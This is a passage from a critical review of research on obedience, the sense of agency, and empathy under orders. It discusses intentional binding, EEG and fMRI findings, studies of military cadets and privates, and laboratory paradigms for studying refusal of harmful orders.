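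Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, tested whether people who show strong binding also report strong agency. Seventy-eight people in Budapest pressed a key that produced a tone after 200, 400 or 1,200 ms, then reproduced the interval by holding down the space bar. For comparison, they also reproduced intervals between two computer-played tones. After each block of key presses, they rated from 1 to 9 how confident they were that they had produced the tones. A separate task measured sensory attenuation through judgements of loudness.

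Binding at one delay correlated with binding at the others (0.41 to 0.72), so the measure was reasonably consistent within the session. But binding did not correlate significantly with the ratings from the same task (0.17, 0.08 and 0.13). Nor did it correlate significantly with sensory attenuation (0.13 to 0.25), although both are supposed to be implicit measures of agency. The weak correlations are therefore not limited to comparisons between implicit measures and explicit ratings.

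With 78 participants, a true correlation of about 0.3 between binding and ratings remains possible. Dewey and Knoblich point out that participants had little reason to doubt that they were causing the tones. Their ratings may have reflected this knowledge and very little feeling of control, so the measures might agree better when it is unclear who caused what. Both measures can also respond to the same change of circumstances while correlating only weakly across individuals. Orders affect both in executors, even if the people with the longest estimates are not the ones with the lowest ratings.

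Le, Burke and Bayliss (2025), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, report that a single change pushed the measures in opposite directions, which makes it easier to establish that there are two processes. Participants had to stop a growing circle before it turned red, either alone or with "Bobby", a virtual partner who could also stop it. When participants stopped it themselves, a tone sounded and the circle changed colour between 0.6 and 1.25 seconds later, and they reproduced that interval.

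In the first experiment, with 123 people, the average rating of control fell from 69 to 63 out of 100 when Bobby could act. Yet binding grew stronger, as reproduced intervals fell from 98% to 91% of their real length. In the second experiment, with 102 people, ratings fell from 72 to 62 and reproduced intervals from 89% to 84%. Neither measure changed detectably when Bobby only watched.

Le and colleagues propose that ratings reflect how people consciously divide responsibility, and that binding reflects how strongly they link an action to its effect. They also suggest that binding increased because a participant with a partner had a real choice between acting and waiting. The fall in ratings is well supported, but the evidence for stronger binding is weak, with a Bayes factor of only about 3 for both experiments combined. Participants also acted less often when Bobby could step in, so the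 trials in the two conditions may not be fully comparable. If binding does rise while ratings fall, neither noise nor a lack of sensitivity in one measure could explain it.

### One's own movement

Binding may also depend on the link between a person's own movement and its direct effect. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard initially considered this explanation for Experiment 1, in which commanders did not move, so they gave commanders a key to press in Experiment 2. The result did not change, but the explanation could still hold, because the direct effect of the commander's press was an instruction on a screen. The commander estimated the time to a tone that came only after somebody else had read the instruction and acted on it. Pfister's leaders fit the same pattern, since they showed binding for the follower's action but not for its outcome.

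When people rate their own agency, they can consider the whole chain of events. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) describes work by Kumar and Srinivasan in which control over the details of a movement stopped affecting people's sense of agency once they controlled the goal. A commander controls the goal without making the movement that causes the harm, so her high rating is unsurprising.

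This explanation best accounts for the commanders' results and is compatible with the idea of two processes. It also weakens the pessimistic conclusion. If binding is barely sensitive to what people bring about through others, a commander's unchanged estimates are not evidence that she feels little agency over what she orders. The explanation does not account for the executors' results, because they press the key themselves in every condition and still give longer estimates under orders.

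An experiment could test this by keeping the commander's key press and the total delay before the tone the same. The tone would follow her press directly, through a machine that visibly presses a second key, or through what she believes is a person in another room. If her estimates of the delay lengthened with the machine and no further with the supposed person, binding would depend on how direct the effect is and would be the wrong tool for studying commanders. If her estimates lengthened only with the supposed person, handing the act to someone else would have an effect of its own, and the pessimistic hypothesis would have the support it now lacks.

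## Civilians, privates and officers compared

Most participants in these experiments were students who took or gave orders for a single session. Soldiers do so for years, and those who mostly obey may come to feel little difference between obeying and choosing. But armies also train officers to answer for what they and their subordinates do, which could strengthen their sense of agency. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* tested both ideas in two studies of Belgian men.

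### First-year cadets and students

Study 1 compared 38 first-year officer cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy with 39 civilian students. As in the earlier shock experiments, paired participants took turns as agent and victim, and the agent earned 5 cents per shock. Half of each group took orders from a senior captain in uniform, and the other half from a scientist in civilian clothes.

To compare groups, the researchers standardised each man's interval estimates by subtracting his average and dividing by his standard deviation. A score below zero means that an interval seemed shorter than usual for him. The students' scores averaged −0.17 under free choice and 0.11 under orders (p = 0.001). The cadets' scores did not differ significantly between the two conditions, and the Bayes factor of 0.26 favoured no effect by nearly four to one. Whether the captain or the scientist gave the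 orders made no detectable difference to either group.

The auditory N1 shrank from −9.2 µV under free choice to −7.1 µV under orders, with no detectable difference between the groups. The cadets' brains therefore responded less to the tone under orders, as the students' did, even though the cadets' time estimates did not change.

### Privates and senior cadets

Study 2 compared 28 new first-year cadets, 27 privates and 30 senior cadets who had reached the rank of lieutenant. A senior captain tested all three groups. The privates and senior cadets had served for about five years. The table combines the two studies.

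| Group | Standardised interval estimates | Auditory N1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civilian students | Longer under orders (−0.17 free, 0.11 ordered) | Smaller under orders |
| First-year cadets | No detectable difference in either study | Smaller under orders (−10.3 µV free, −7.7 µV ordered in Study 2) |
| Privates | No detectable difference | Small in both conditions (−7.8 µV free, −6.9 µV ordered) |
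| Senior cadets | Longer under orders (−0.13 free, 0.09 ordered) | Large in both conditions (−10.9 µV free, −10.7 µV ordered) |

Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues conclude that first-year cadets and privates have a weak sense of agency even when they choose freely. They suggest that regularly taking orders creates a new "normality", in which acting voluntarily comes to resemble obeying. Officer training seems to reverse this loss of agency. Under free choice, senior cadets had lower scores than privates (p = 0.025), indicating a stronger sense of agency, though their scores were not significantly lower than first-year cadets' (p = 0.078).

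The evidence that the groups differ is modest. In Study 2, the test of whether orders affected the three groups' estimates differently gave p = 0.044, and the same test for the N1 was just short of significance at the 0.05 level. The result for first-year cadets is firmer because it appeared in both studies, in 66 men altogether. Binding and the N1 also showed a different combination of results in each of the four groups, which would be odd if both tracked the sense of agency.

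The senior cadets' apparent advantage in binding was limited to free choice. Under orders, their estimates were no shorter than anyone else's, so officer training may do little for an officer's sense of agency when he is ordered to hurt someone. Only their N1 held up under orders, and education might explain why it was larger than the privates'. The senior cadets had master's degrees, while privates need only an elementary school certificate, and people with more schooling tend to have a larger N1. The researchers reply that the first-year cadets' N1 under free choice was about as large as the senior cadets', though they had five fewer years of education. This addresses years of schooling, but not other differences between men who enter an academy and men who enlist as privates.

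Under orders, every group lost the same option and heard the same kind of instruction, yet only some groups gave longer estimates. The researchers infer that neither the lost option nor the added instruction explains why orders affect binding. This is a fair argument against a purely mechanical explanation, but some people may mind losing an option more than others do.

### Two readings of a small difference

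Standardising creates a more basic problem for the claim that cadets and privates feel little agency even when free, because it compares each man only with himself. Suppose one cadet's estimates average 450 ms both under orders and when free, and another's average 350 ms in both conditions. On the usual interpretation, the first feels little agency throughout and the second feels a lot. But after standardising, both score about zero in both conditions. A score near zero under free choice therefore shows that being free made little difference to a man's estimates, not that he felt little agency.

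The unstandardised estimates would not resolve this either, because people use the scale differently. A passive condition like the one in the 2016 study would have given each group a baseline.

*The obedient mind and the volitional brain* interprets a small difference in the opposite way. In this 2021 study, 25 civilians in London lay in a brain scanner while a recorded voice either told them whether to shock a partner in the next room or said they could decide. Another 25 people did the same task outside the scanner. Outside, participants underestimated the interval by 192 ms under free choice and 176 ms under orders (p = 0.036, one-tailed). Inside, the figures were 73 and 74 ms, so orders had no detectable effect on binding, although they lowered responsibility ratings by more than 60%.

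The researchers suggest that orders had less force in the scanner because the experimenter was in another room, noting that Milgram's participants disobeyed far more often when he gave his orders by telephone. But the experimenter was also absent in the Utrecht replication, and orders still lengthened estimates there by 21 ms. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the scanner result is compatible with an effect of up to about 19 ms. It is therefore evidence against an effect as large as the one in Brussels in 2016, but little evidence against one similar to Utrecht's.

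Orders made no difference to binding on average, but they affected some people in the scanner more than others. Under orders, the medial frontal gyrus, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, was relatively more active in people whose binding weakened least, and also in people whose responsibility ratings fell least. Earlier studies had linked this region to resolving conflicts between competing actions and to holding back planned ones. The researchers suggest that some people continue to exercise their will while obeying, and that this preserves their sense of agency.

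But binding that hardly changes under orders may have been weak to begin with, which is how the 2020 study interpreted the same pattern in first-year cadets. The 2021 article acknowledges that a large difference could come from either less binding under orders or more binding under free choice. The same small difference is therefore interpreted as a resilient sense of agency in civilians and an eroded one in soldiers, though the time estimates alone give no reason to treat the two groups differently.

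The link with the medial frontal gyrus also needs replication. It is a correlation among 25 people, in a region the researchers found by searching the whole brain, and a person's binding can vary a lot from day to day. The activity might reflect discomfort with the orders without protecting anyone's sense of agency.

### Officer cadets in the scanner

For *Neural correlates of the sense of agency* (2025), Caspar, Rovai and colleagues scanned civilians and officer cadets acting as agents and as commanders. In both roles, participants either chose freely or followed orders. The study included 19 cadets and 24 civilians, according to *Do we feel less moral responsibility when following orders?* (2025), a press release from the study's funder, the BIAL Foundation.

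Binding was weaker under orders in both roles. The result for commanders is surprising, because the 2022 study of commanders and intermediaries found no difference in binding between deciding on an order and passing one on. Binding correlated with activity in several regions, including parts of the frontal gyri, the precuneus (towards the back of the brain, between the two hemispheres) and the occipital lobe, which processes vision. The researchers do not list the medial frontal gyrus among the main regions, so the study does not clearly support the 2021 finding.

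After correcting for multiple comparisons, the researchers found no significant differences between cadets and civilians. They conclude that people's daily environments have minimal influence on the neural basis of moral decisions, which is too strong a claim for a study of 43 people. With groups of this size, even a single comparison would have only a slightly better than even chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between students and first-year cadets in 2020. A search across the whole brain would need an even larger difference. The two groups may also differ in situations that the study did not include. *A neuroscience approach to investigating how hierarchy influences moral behaviour*, a summary of the wider project, reports a reduced sense of agency in military participants who refused orders.

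The 2020 and 2025 studies tested different groups, so their results do not necessarily conflict. In 2020, orders had no detectable effect on binding in first-year cadets and privates, while the senior cadets' results resembled the civilians'. Axel Cleeremans, who co-wrote both articles, stresses in the BIAL Foundation release that the 2025 participants were officers trained to take responsibility, and that low rank might still matter. Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, also note that the differences from civilians were larger for privates and junior cadets. They could not include other ranks in their own scanning study because they did not get permission to take them to the hospital for long enough.

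The studies also measured different things. In 2020, the researchers compared how much orders changed each group's time estimates and N1, while the 2025 conclusion about daily environments is about the brain regions associated with binding. Privates and civilians could rely on the same regions and still differ in how much an order weakens their binding. A direct test would require privates, officers and civilians to do the same task in the same study, which nobody has yet done. Even in 2020, Study 2 included no civilians, so the resemblance between senior cadets and civilians rests on a comparison across two studies.

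### Training or self-selection

Even a reliable difference between privates and officers would not show that military life had caused it. Both 2020 studies were cross-sectional, meaning they compared different people at one point in time, and the men who became officers may have differed from the privates before any of them joined. The 2020 article calls its suggestions about training tentative for this reason. But the press release from CRCN, the Brussels research centre behind the article, is titled *Military members can learn to strengthen their sense of agency*, which implies that training has this effect.

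Study 1 somewhat supports self-selection. The researchers tested the first-year cadets at the very beginning of their training, before the hierarchy had much time to change them, yet orders already affected their estimates less than the students'. Age could also explain the difference, since the cadets averaged 18.6 years and the students 21.9.

Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues looked for signs of self-selection. The cadets were less impulsive than the students and scored higher on social dominance, a preference for some groups to rank above others. But neither trait predicted how much orders affected a man's estimates. The students' results also did not depend on how well they thought they would suit the military. These checks make a few traits unlikely explanations, but many others remain possible.

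The researchers also considered whether the senior cadets' results reflected who stayed in training rather than the training itself. If people with a strong sense of agency are more likely to complete officer training, those who stay should already have had it as first-year cadets. A follow-up three years after Study 2, described in the press release for *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, found instead that the cadets who stayed had shown weaker binding and a smaller N1 under free choice than those who left.

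This counts against the idea that the senior cadets were a select group with an unusually strong sense of agency from the start. The researchers propose that cadets first lose some of their sense of agency and then regain it as they become officers, but nobody has observed both changes in the same men. The follow-up also raises another possible explanation for the privates' results. People with weak binding may be more likely to stay in the military, so privates with five years' service could show weak binding even if taking orders had never changed them.

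Following people from before they decide whether to enter the military can separate the effects of self-selection and training. *Military Training and Personality Trait Development* did this for personality in young German men. Those who were less agreeable, less neurotic and less open to experience while at school were more likely to join. Recruits were also less agreeable after training than a control group, and remained so five years later. Self-selection and training can therefore both contribute to the same difference, in this case lower agreeableness.

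In *Personality Change Through Military Training in Switzerland*, Heitz, Annen and Bleidorn assessed soldiers and civilians four times over 54 weeks, starting with 1,191 soldiers and 441 civilians. The soldiers were already more conscientious at the start, and their conscientiousness then rose more than the civilians' during 18 weeks of basic training. However, the total sample shrank from 1,632 to 288.

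A similar study of agency would test future privates, future officers and civilians before anyone enlisted, then repeat the task after one year and five years. Suppose that orders lengthen estimates by 50 ms in future privates and in civilians before enlistment, and that a year later the effect is 10 ms in the privates and 45 ms in the civilians. The civilians' drop of 5 ms would show the effect of practice and age, and the other 35 ms of the privates' 40 ms drop could reasonably count as an effect of military life. If the effect in future privates was already 10 ms before they enlisted, and stayed there, self-selection would be the better explanation. The researchers would also have to keep testing people who left the military, because otherwise a change in who remained could look like a change in the soldiers themselves.

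Even this design could not fully isolate the effect of officer training, because future officers also study for a degree and expect to command. An academy could test whether training in accountability strengthens the sense of agency by randomly assigning some classes of cadets to an extra course on responsibility for orders, and measuring the sense of agency in all the classes before and after it.

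## Responses to the victim's pain, and guilt, under orders

Executors in the shock experiments also saw another person get hurt. Time estimates and brain responses to a tone are poor measures of how they reacted to that. If orders dull this reaction, they may weaken one of the things that normally stop people from hurting each other. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues tested whether orders do this in *Obeying orders reduces vicarious brain activation towards victims' pain* (2020). Under orders, several regions of the executors' brains responded less to the victim's shocks, and the executors rated the shocks as less painful.

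### What executors saw

*When we follow orders to hurt someone, we feel their pain less* (Young, 2020) describes an experiment in which 40 people, mostly women, worked in pairs and took turns as executor and victim. The executor lay in a brain scanner and watched live video of the victim's hand in another room. In two blocks of 30 trials, she heard "you can decide". In the other two, she heard an order to give a shock on half of the trials and an order not to on the rest. She earned 5 cents per shock throughout, and the researchers had told her that every shock would have the same intensity.

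The 2022 study of commanders and intermediaries by Caspar and colleagues kept the same trial structure. The shock came 2.5 to 6 seconds after the key press and made the victim's hand visibly twitch. The long, variable delay lets researchers separate brain activity linked to pressing the key from activity linked to seeing the shock. But it is too long for interval estimates, so the study's evidence about agency comes from responsibility ratings.

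Payment, shock intensity and the number of trials were the same in both conditions, but executors gave an average of 23 shocks in the 60 free trials and were told to give 30 in the 60 ordered trials. The experimenter was also in the room only when giving orders, as Ellwood (2021) notes in *Brain imaging study reveals blunted empathic response to others’ pain*. Her presence could have distracted executors from the video.

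To isolate the response to the shock, the researchers subtract brain activity on trials without a shock from activity on trials with one, separately for each condition. Suppose a region's activity is 8 units with a shock and 3 without under free choice, and 7 with and 4 without under orders. The response to the shock is 5 units under free choice and 3 under orders. The subtraction removes anything that affects all trials in a condition equally, such as the noise of an extra person in the room, but not the effect of watching the hand less closely, because inattention matters more when there is something to see. A smaller difference can also come partly from higher activity on trials without a shock, as it does here, where that activity is 4 units under orders and 3 under free choice.

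### What changed under orders

When executors acted under orders, their brain response to the victim's pain was weaker in the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex, the temporoparietal junction (where the temporal and parietal lobes meet), the middle temporal gyrus and the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Ellwood writes that they also reported feeling less bad, less sorry and less responsible.

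The researchers also looked at patterns of activity across the brain that earlier studies had linked to particular experiences. Young reports that two of these patterns were weaker under orders: the "vicarious pain signature", linked to seeing others in pain, and the "interpersonal guilt signature", linked to guilt about having harmed someone.

Caspar and colleagues reanalysed the 2020 scans for their study of commanders and found that executors under orders still responded clearly to the shocks, as measured by a pattern of brain activity for seeing body parts in pain (Bayes factor above 17).

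### Vicarious activation and felt empathy

Vicarious activation is activity in brain regions that respond to a person's own pain when she sees somebody else in pain. This activity doesn't necessarily mean that she shares the other person's pain, and a drop in it doesn't necessarily mean that she shares less, because the same region can be active for different reasons. Zaki, Ochsner and colleagues (2007) scanned people while they felt painful heat or watched others get hurt, to test whether the shared activity in the insula and cingulate cortex comes from distinct but overlapping networks. Brain scans can't easily rule this out, because each point in the images averages over a very large number of neurons.

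Inferring a mental state from activity in a brain region is called reverse inference. How well it works depends on how often the region is active when people are not in that state. Suppose a region is active in 90% of situations where people feel empathy and 40% of those where they do not, and both kinds of situation are equally common. Activity there raises the probability of empathy from 50% to 69% (0.45 ÷ 0.65). If the region were active in only 10% of situations without empathy, the probability would rise to 90%.

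Activity in the cingulate cortex is poor evidence of any one feeling. *When the brain says “No!”* links the anterior cingulate to guilt and to conflict between competing responses, and a neighbouring part of the cingulate to empathy for pain. It also links the temporoparietal junction to guilt and to working out what other people are thinking. A weaker response in these regions could therefore mean less guilt, less empathy, less conflict or less thought about the victim.

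Less brain activity does not necessarily mean less empathy either. The review *Neural Mechanisms With Respect to Different Paradigms and Relevant Regulatory Factors* describes an experiment by Preis and colleagues in which some participants felt a painful stimulus before seeing pictures of it. These participants showed less activity in the right anterior insula and the midcingulate cortex than people who had only felt a gentle touch, but more activity in regions linked to taking another's perspective. Knowing how the pain felt is unlikely to have made them empathise less.

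There is better evidence that these regions matter for reactions to others' pain in general. Caspar and colleagues cite experiments in which deactivating rodents' anterior cingulate cortex made them less distressed by another animal's distress, and less sensitive to its pain when choosing between rewards. In people with electrodes inside the brain, insula activity tracked how much pain they thought someone else was in. These findings make it reasonable to take a weaker response in these regions seriously, but they do not show which feeling has changed.

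Whole-brain patterns are a more specific measure than activity in the insula alone. Researchers train a computer to recognise the brain activity that occurs when people see body parts in pain, which gives each point in the brain a weight. They multiply the activity at each point in a new scan by its weight and add up the results. A high score means the scan resembles the trained pattern. But a pattern trained on pictures of pain mainly indicates that someone is seeing pain, so a surgeon might score highly without feeling any distress.

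### An EEG follow-up

*Does the cowl make the monk?* (Pech and Caspar, 2023) again compared free and ordered shocks, this time with EEG. Forty people came to the laboratory on three consecutive days and wore their own clothes, a military uniform or a Red Cross uniform. It measured the P3, as in the 2022 EEG studies, and the late positive potential (LPP), which follows the P3 and is also larger when people see someone in pain. The table gives the average difference between trials with and without a shock.

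| Brain potential | Free choice | Under orders | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P3 | 1.77 µV | 1.27 µV | 0.042 |
| Early LPP | 1.88 µV | 1.23 µV | 0.014 |
| Late LPP | No significant difference | No significant difference | Above 0.2 |

The P3 response was 28% smaller under orders, and the early LPP response was 35% smaller. These results support the 2020 finding with a different method, but the evidence is modest. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests the true P3 difference could be anywhere from almost zero to about 1 µV. With a strict correction for testing three potentials, only the early LPP result would remain significant. The null result for the late LPP is hard to interpret because, according to the article, the recordings ended 1.2 seconds after the tone but the measurement window ran to 1.4 seconds.

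The effect of orders on the P3 also varied with what people wore. When participants wore their own clothes, the response fell from 1.92 µV under free choice to 0.81 µV under orders (p = 0.006), but the difference was not significant in either uniform. The effect of orders on interval estimates was significant only in the military uniform. If orders reduced the response to pain by weakening the sense of agency, both effects should have appeared in the same sessions. These differences between outfits may be due to chance because each analysis included only about 25 people, but they don't support the idea that one effect causes the other.

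The P3 and LPP responses to freely chosen shocks shrank over the three days, while responses to ordered shocks did not decline significantly. The difference between the two may therefore be largest when the task is new, which matters for soldiers and others who routinely follow orders.

Both studies also have a selection problem. Pech and Caspar left 13 of their 40 participants out of the EEG analysis because they had freely given fewer than five shocks, too few for a reliable average. The 2022 imaging study excluded 12 of 40 for the same reason. The brain results therefore don't cover people who almost always refuse to hurt a stranger for 5 cents when they have the choice.

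*The obedient mind and the volitional brain* describes a London imaging study in which no brain region was significantly more active under free choice than under orders. The analysis covered the time from the instruction to the tone, when executors were deciding and acting. It did not measure their response to the victim's pain, so the result is not a failed replication.

### Less pain, less concern or less blame

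An executor under orders could see less pain in the victim's twitching hand, see the same pain but care less about it, or see it and care as much as ever but feel that the pain was not her fault. The table shows how the 2020 findings relate to these possibilities.

| Finding under orders | Most direct reading | Other possible readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower pain ratings | Perceives less pain | Plays down the harm; watches less closely |
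| Weaker vicarious pain pattern | Perceives less pain | Cares less; watches less closely |
| Feels less bad | Cares less or feels less to blame | Perceives less pain |
| Feels less sorry | Feels less to blame | Cares less |
| Feels less responsible | Feels less to blame | Wants to appear blameless |
| Weaker guilt pattern | Feels less to blame | Another change in overlapping regions |

Lower responsibility ratings under orders are the best-supported finding and appear in study after study. Executors also rated the victim's pain as lower under orders, which is more surprising because they knew that the shocks were equally strong. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues interpret this as a sign that orders affect how people perceive pain as well as how they feel about it. Executors may also have described the pain as mild to feel better about causing it. However, that motive might be stronger after a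 free choice, when they had nobody else to blame, and they rated the pain as higher in that condition.

The 2022 EEG study of commanders and intermediaries also did not find the effect on pain ratings. Its thirty participants rated the shocks at an average of 399 on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and the data favoured no difference between deciding on an order and relaying one. None of them gave the shocks, so this does not contradict the 2020 result, but it suggests that following an order does not always make pain look milder.

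Varying the strength of the shocks without telling the executors would help to show whether orders make them perceive less pain or make them understate it to excuse themselves. Suppose that free executors rate weak, medium and strong shocks at 200, 400 and 600. If executors under orders gave ratings of 200, 300 and 400, they would have become less sensitive to differences in the victim's pain. If they gave 100, 300 and 500, they would be able to tell the shocks apart as well as before but would be describing all of them as milder.

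The 2020 study did not measure concern for the victim independently of perceived pain and guilt. People may feel bad because someone is suffering or because they caused the suffering. Perceived pain also affects concern. In the experiments reported in *Neural mechanisms of modulations of empathy and altruism*, changing whether people believed someone was really in pain changed how much empathy they reported.

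Some evidence suggests that people under orders still care about the harm they cause. In *Psychopathic traits mediate guilt-related anterior midcingulate activity under authority pressure*, a brain-imaging study with virtual harm, participants took slightly longer to carry out harmful orders than neutral ones (3.13 vs. 3.01 seconds, p < 0.001). This may reflect reluctance, or harmful scenes may take longer to process.

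The London study even raises the possibility that orders make it easier to think about the victim. Under free choice, people who gave many shocks showed less activity in areas linked to thinking about other people's minds than people who gave few. Under orders, activity in these areas was similarly high in both groups. The researchers tentatively suggest that people find it easier to think about what they are doing when they can place responsibility on someone else. This is a reverse inference, from brain activity to mental state, but it is more consistent with people feeling less to blame under orders than with their caring less about the victim.

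### Did choosing make people feel more?

In the 2020 study, executors gave fewer shocks when free than under orders, and they responded more strongly to each one. The lower number is weak evidence that they held back out of sympathy for the victim, or that freedom makes people kinder, because the experimenters fixed the number of ordered shocks at 30. Had they ordered 15, free executors would have given more shocks than executors under orders. In the London study, executors in the scanner freely gave about 26 shocks in 48 trials, slightly more than the 24 that the experimenters ordered.

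Stronger empathy also cannot easily explain the stronger response to free shocks. A free executor gives a shock only when she is willing to, perhaps when she feels less for the victim, whereas an executor under orders gives it regardless of how she feels. This selection should make the average response to free shocks weaker. More probably, choosing the shock made her respond more to its result, either because she felt responsible or because she paid more attention to an outcome she had decided on.

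Cui, Abdelgabar and colleagues (2015), in *Responsibility modulates pain-matrix activation elicited by the expressions of others in pain*, also found weaker brain responses to a person's pain when the participant was not solely responsible for it. This supports the view that responsibility affects the brain's response, but it does not establish that the response is empathy rather than guilt.

Differences in how strongly people respond to a victim's pain may still influence their choices. Among the commanders in the 2022 EEG study, those with a larger late LPP response to the victim's pain ordered fewer shocks (r = −0.56). The correlation was similar in the first and second halves of the trials, so it probably isn't explained by people who order more shocks getting used to seeing them. The late LPP was measured 650 to 900 ms after the tone, which falls within what Pech and Caspar call the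 early LPP (500 to 950 ms), a response that shrank under orders. The response that orders weaken may therefore be related to the one associated with ordering fewer shocks.

A University of Amsterdam news item concludes that reduced activity in brain regions for empathy and guilt at least partly explains why people can commit highly immoral acts under orders. The 2020 experiment did not test this. It measured how people responded to shocks they had already given, so the weaker response could be an effect of obeying rather than a cause of it. Testing the claim requires experiments in which people can and do refuse. In one such experiment, reported in Caspar, Gishoma and Magalhaes de Saldanha da Gama's *On the cognitive mechanisms supporting prosocial disobedience in a post-genocidal context* (2022), people who responded more strongly to the victim's pain while obeying also refused more often.

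## Who refuses harmful orders in the laboratory

Caspar (2021) reports in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* that only 27 of the roughly 800 volunteers she had tested over the years disobeyed her orders. Of these, 21 refused to hurt another person, three did the opposite of whatever she told them, and three gave shocks when she had told them not to.

The procedure probably discouraged refusal. Volunteers had agreed to help with research, and some said afterwards that they followed orders because they could spare the victim in the free-choice blocks. Milgram's method produced more refusals, but each participant could refuse only once, by ending the session. This makes it unsuitable for brain recordings, which have to be averaged over many trials.

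### Making refusal possible

Caspar changed the procedure and tested it on 180 volunteers, who again worked in pairs and swapped roles. She gave the orders from another room, because Milgram had found more disobedience when the experimenter was absent. The agent watched live video of the victim's hand and heard 96 recorded orders through headphones, 64 to give a shock and 32 not to. Both buttons worked whatever the order. Caspar did not tell the volunteers that they could disobey. If they asked, she said that she could not force them but that following orders would be better for the experiment.

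Her main measure is the rate of prosocial disobedience, which is the share of shock orders that a person refuses. Someone who refuses 16 of the 64 orders has a rate of 25%. The table shows the six versions of the task, with 30 people assigned to each.

| Reason given for the task | 5 cents per shock | Free-choice block | People who said they disobeyed deliberately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Yes | Yes | 23 |
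| No | No | Yes | 24 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 8 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 16 |
| No | Yes | No | 24 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 13 |

When Caspar gave people a reason for the task, they refused 20% of orders to shock, compared with 43% when she gave none. She told them she needed to record muscle activity during button presses, and attached electrodes to their fingers to make this convincing. Caspar presents her method as free of cover stories, but this explanation was one, even though the shocks were real. Payment also lowered refusal rates, which were 25% with money and 45% without.

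She found no clear effect of the free-choice block in her main analysis, although a supplementary analysis suggested that including the block reduces refusals. She recommends the last version in the table, because people who refuse an order outside the laboratory usually lose something too.

People who took the agent role second tended to refuse more often if their partners had refused more often (r = 0.51). Some may have been returning a kindness or taking revenge. The main tests treated the two members of a pair as independent, so the p-values are probably somewhat too small.

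### The reasons people gave

The 108 people who had deliberately disobeyed rated ten possible reasons for doing so. Those who gave more weight to moral reasons refused more often (r = 0.55), as did those who gave more weight to contrariness (r = 0.33). Those who wanted more money refused less often (r = −0.49). Of the 70 people who explained why they had obeyed, 31 mentioned helping science, 31 mentioned respect for authority and 17 said the shocks were bearable. Almost all the volunteers knew of Milgram's experiments, but refusal was unrelated to whether they thought disobedience was the point of the study.

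People who refused more often also reported feeling more responsible and feeling worse about the shocks they gave (r = 0.30 for both). Both correlations are modest, each accounting for about 9% of the variation in refusals. Caspar did not measure binding in this study.

### Refusing in a brain scanner

Tricoche, Rovai and Caspar (2024) adapted the task for brain imaging in *When the brain says “No!”*. They expected refusal to involve conflict between the order and the person's own judgement before the decision, the sense of agency around the action, and empathy and guilt after the shock. They also expected it to involve mentalizing, or working out what other people think or feel, which could matter throughout.

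Nobody refused in pilot sessions, because people did not dare to disobey in a hospital. The researchers therefore told participants they were not obliged to follow the instructions. The victim was a confederate, and the researchers secretly reduced her shocks to a painless level that still made her hand twitch. Each participant received 160 orders to give a shock and 80 orders not to. Participants estimated the interval before a tone in one half of the session and sometimes rated the victim's pain in the other.

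About a quarter of the 56 participants in the analysis refused more than 90% of the orders to shock, and about 30% refused fewer than 10%. Five people gave shocks on more than 80% of the trials where the experimenter told them not to. The reasons they gave were mostly money and boredom.

Refusal rates were not significantly related to people's interval estimates (r = 0.08 when standardised), pain ratings (r = −0.11) or how long they took to decide. Unlike in 2021, they were also unrelated to how responsible or bad people said they had felt. Moral reasons again predicted refusal (r = 0.47 and 0.48 in the two halves).

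The scans showed no region that was more active when people refused an order to shock than when they obeyed it. Some regions near the back of the brain, including the temporoparietal junction, were more active when people obeyed. But obeying also meant a shock would follow, so the comparison mixes obedience with the expectation of harm. The researchers tried to separate the two by excluding regions whose activity also differed between obeying an order to shock and obeying an order not to, and only regions in the left hemisphere remained.

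At the moment of decision, people who often refused orders showed more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, when they obeyed an order to shock than when they refused one (r = 0.65 in its upper part and 0.58 in its lower part). The researchers suggest that this activity reflects conflict and a maintained sense of agency, which help people resist. It could also simply reflect doing something unusual, as obeying is for someone who refuses most orders.

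When they obeyed, frequent refusers also showed stronger brain responses to the victim's shocks in regions associated with mentalizing (for example, r = 0.40 in the left temporoparietal junction). This fits the idea that an undiminished response to the victim helps people refuse. But brain activity after one shock did not predict whether a person would refuse the next order. Few trials were suitable for that analysis, so it could easily have missed an effect.

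### Officer cadets

Tricoche and colleagues repeated the task with 53 Belgian officer cadets in their third or fourth year and compared them with the civilians from 2024. The cadets refused somewhat less often (p = 0.04). Six of them refused more than 90% of the orders to shock, compared with 14 civilians, and no cadet repeatedly gave shocks against orders.

Military training is one possible explanation, but the groups also differed in who received the money. Cadets are not allowed to earn extra money during working hours, so the money from their shocks went to a charity or other organisation of their choice. Each order a cadet refused therefore cost that organisation five cents, whereas civilians who refused gave up their own money.

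Cadets who refused orders more often also reported feeling more responsible (r = 0.29 and 0.31 in the two halves), worse (0.47 and 0.59) and sorrier (0.54 and 0.65). Refusal was more strongly linked to feeling bad and sorry in cadets than in civilians. In cadets, it was also associated with activity in the right temporoparietal junction and the insula, while in civilians it was more closely associated with activity in the left temporoparietal junction and the medial prefrontal cortex. Tricoche and colleagues infer that cadets need a more emotional response to the victim before they disobey. This remains speculative, because a direct comparison of the two groups' brain activity during the decision found no significant difference.

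The results for binding seem to conflict. Across both groups, binding was weaker when people disobeyed than when they obeyed. Yet binding was stronger in cadets who refused more often (r = −0.43 between refusals and standardised estimates, where lower estimates mean stronger binding).

Both results are weaker than they look. "Disobeying" included giving forbidden shocks as well as refusing to give ordered ones. In the 2024 data, civilians underestimated the interval by 57 ms when they refused to shock and by 61 ms when they obeyed an order to shock, but overestimated it by 24 ms when they gave a forbidden shock. Forbidden shocks may therefore account for much of the apparent weakening.

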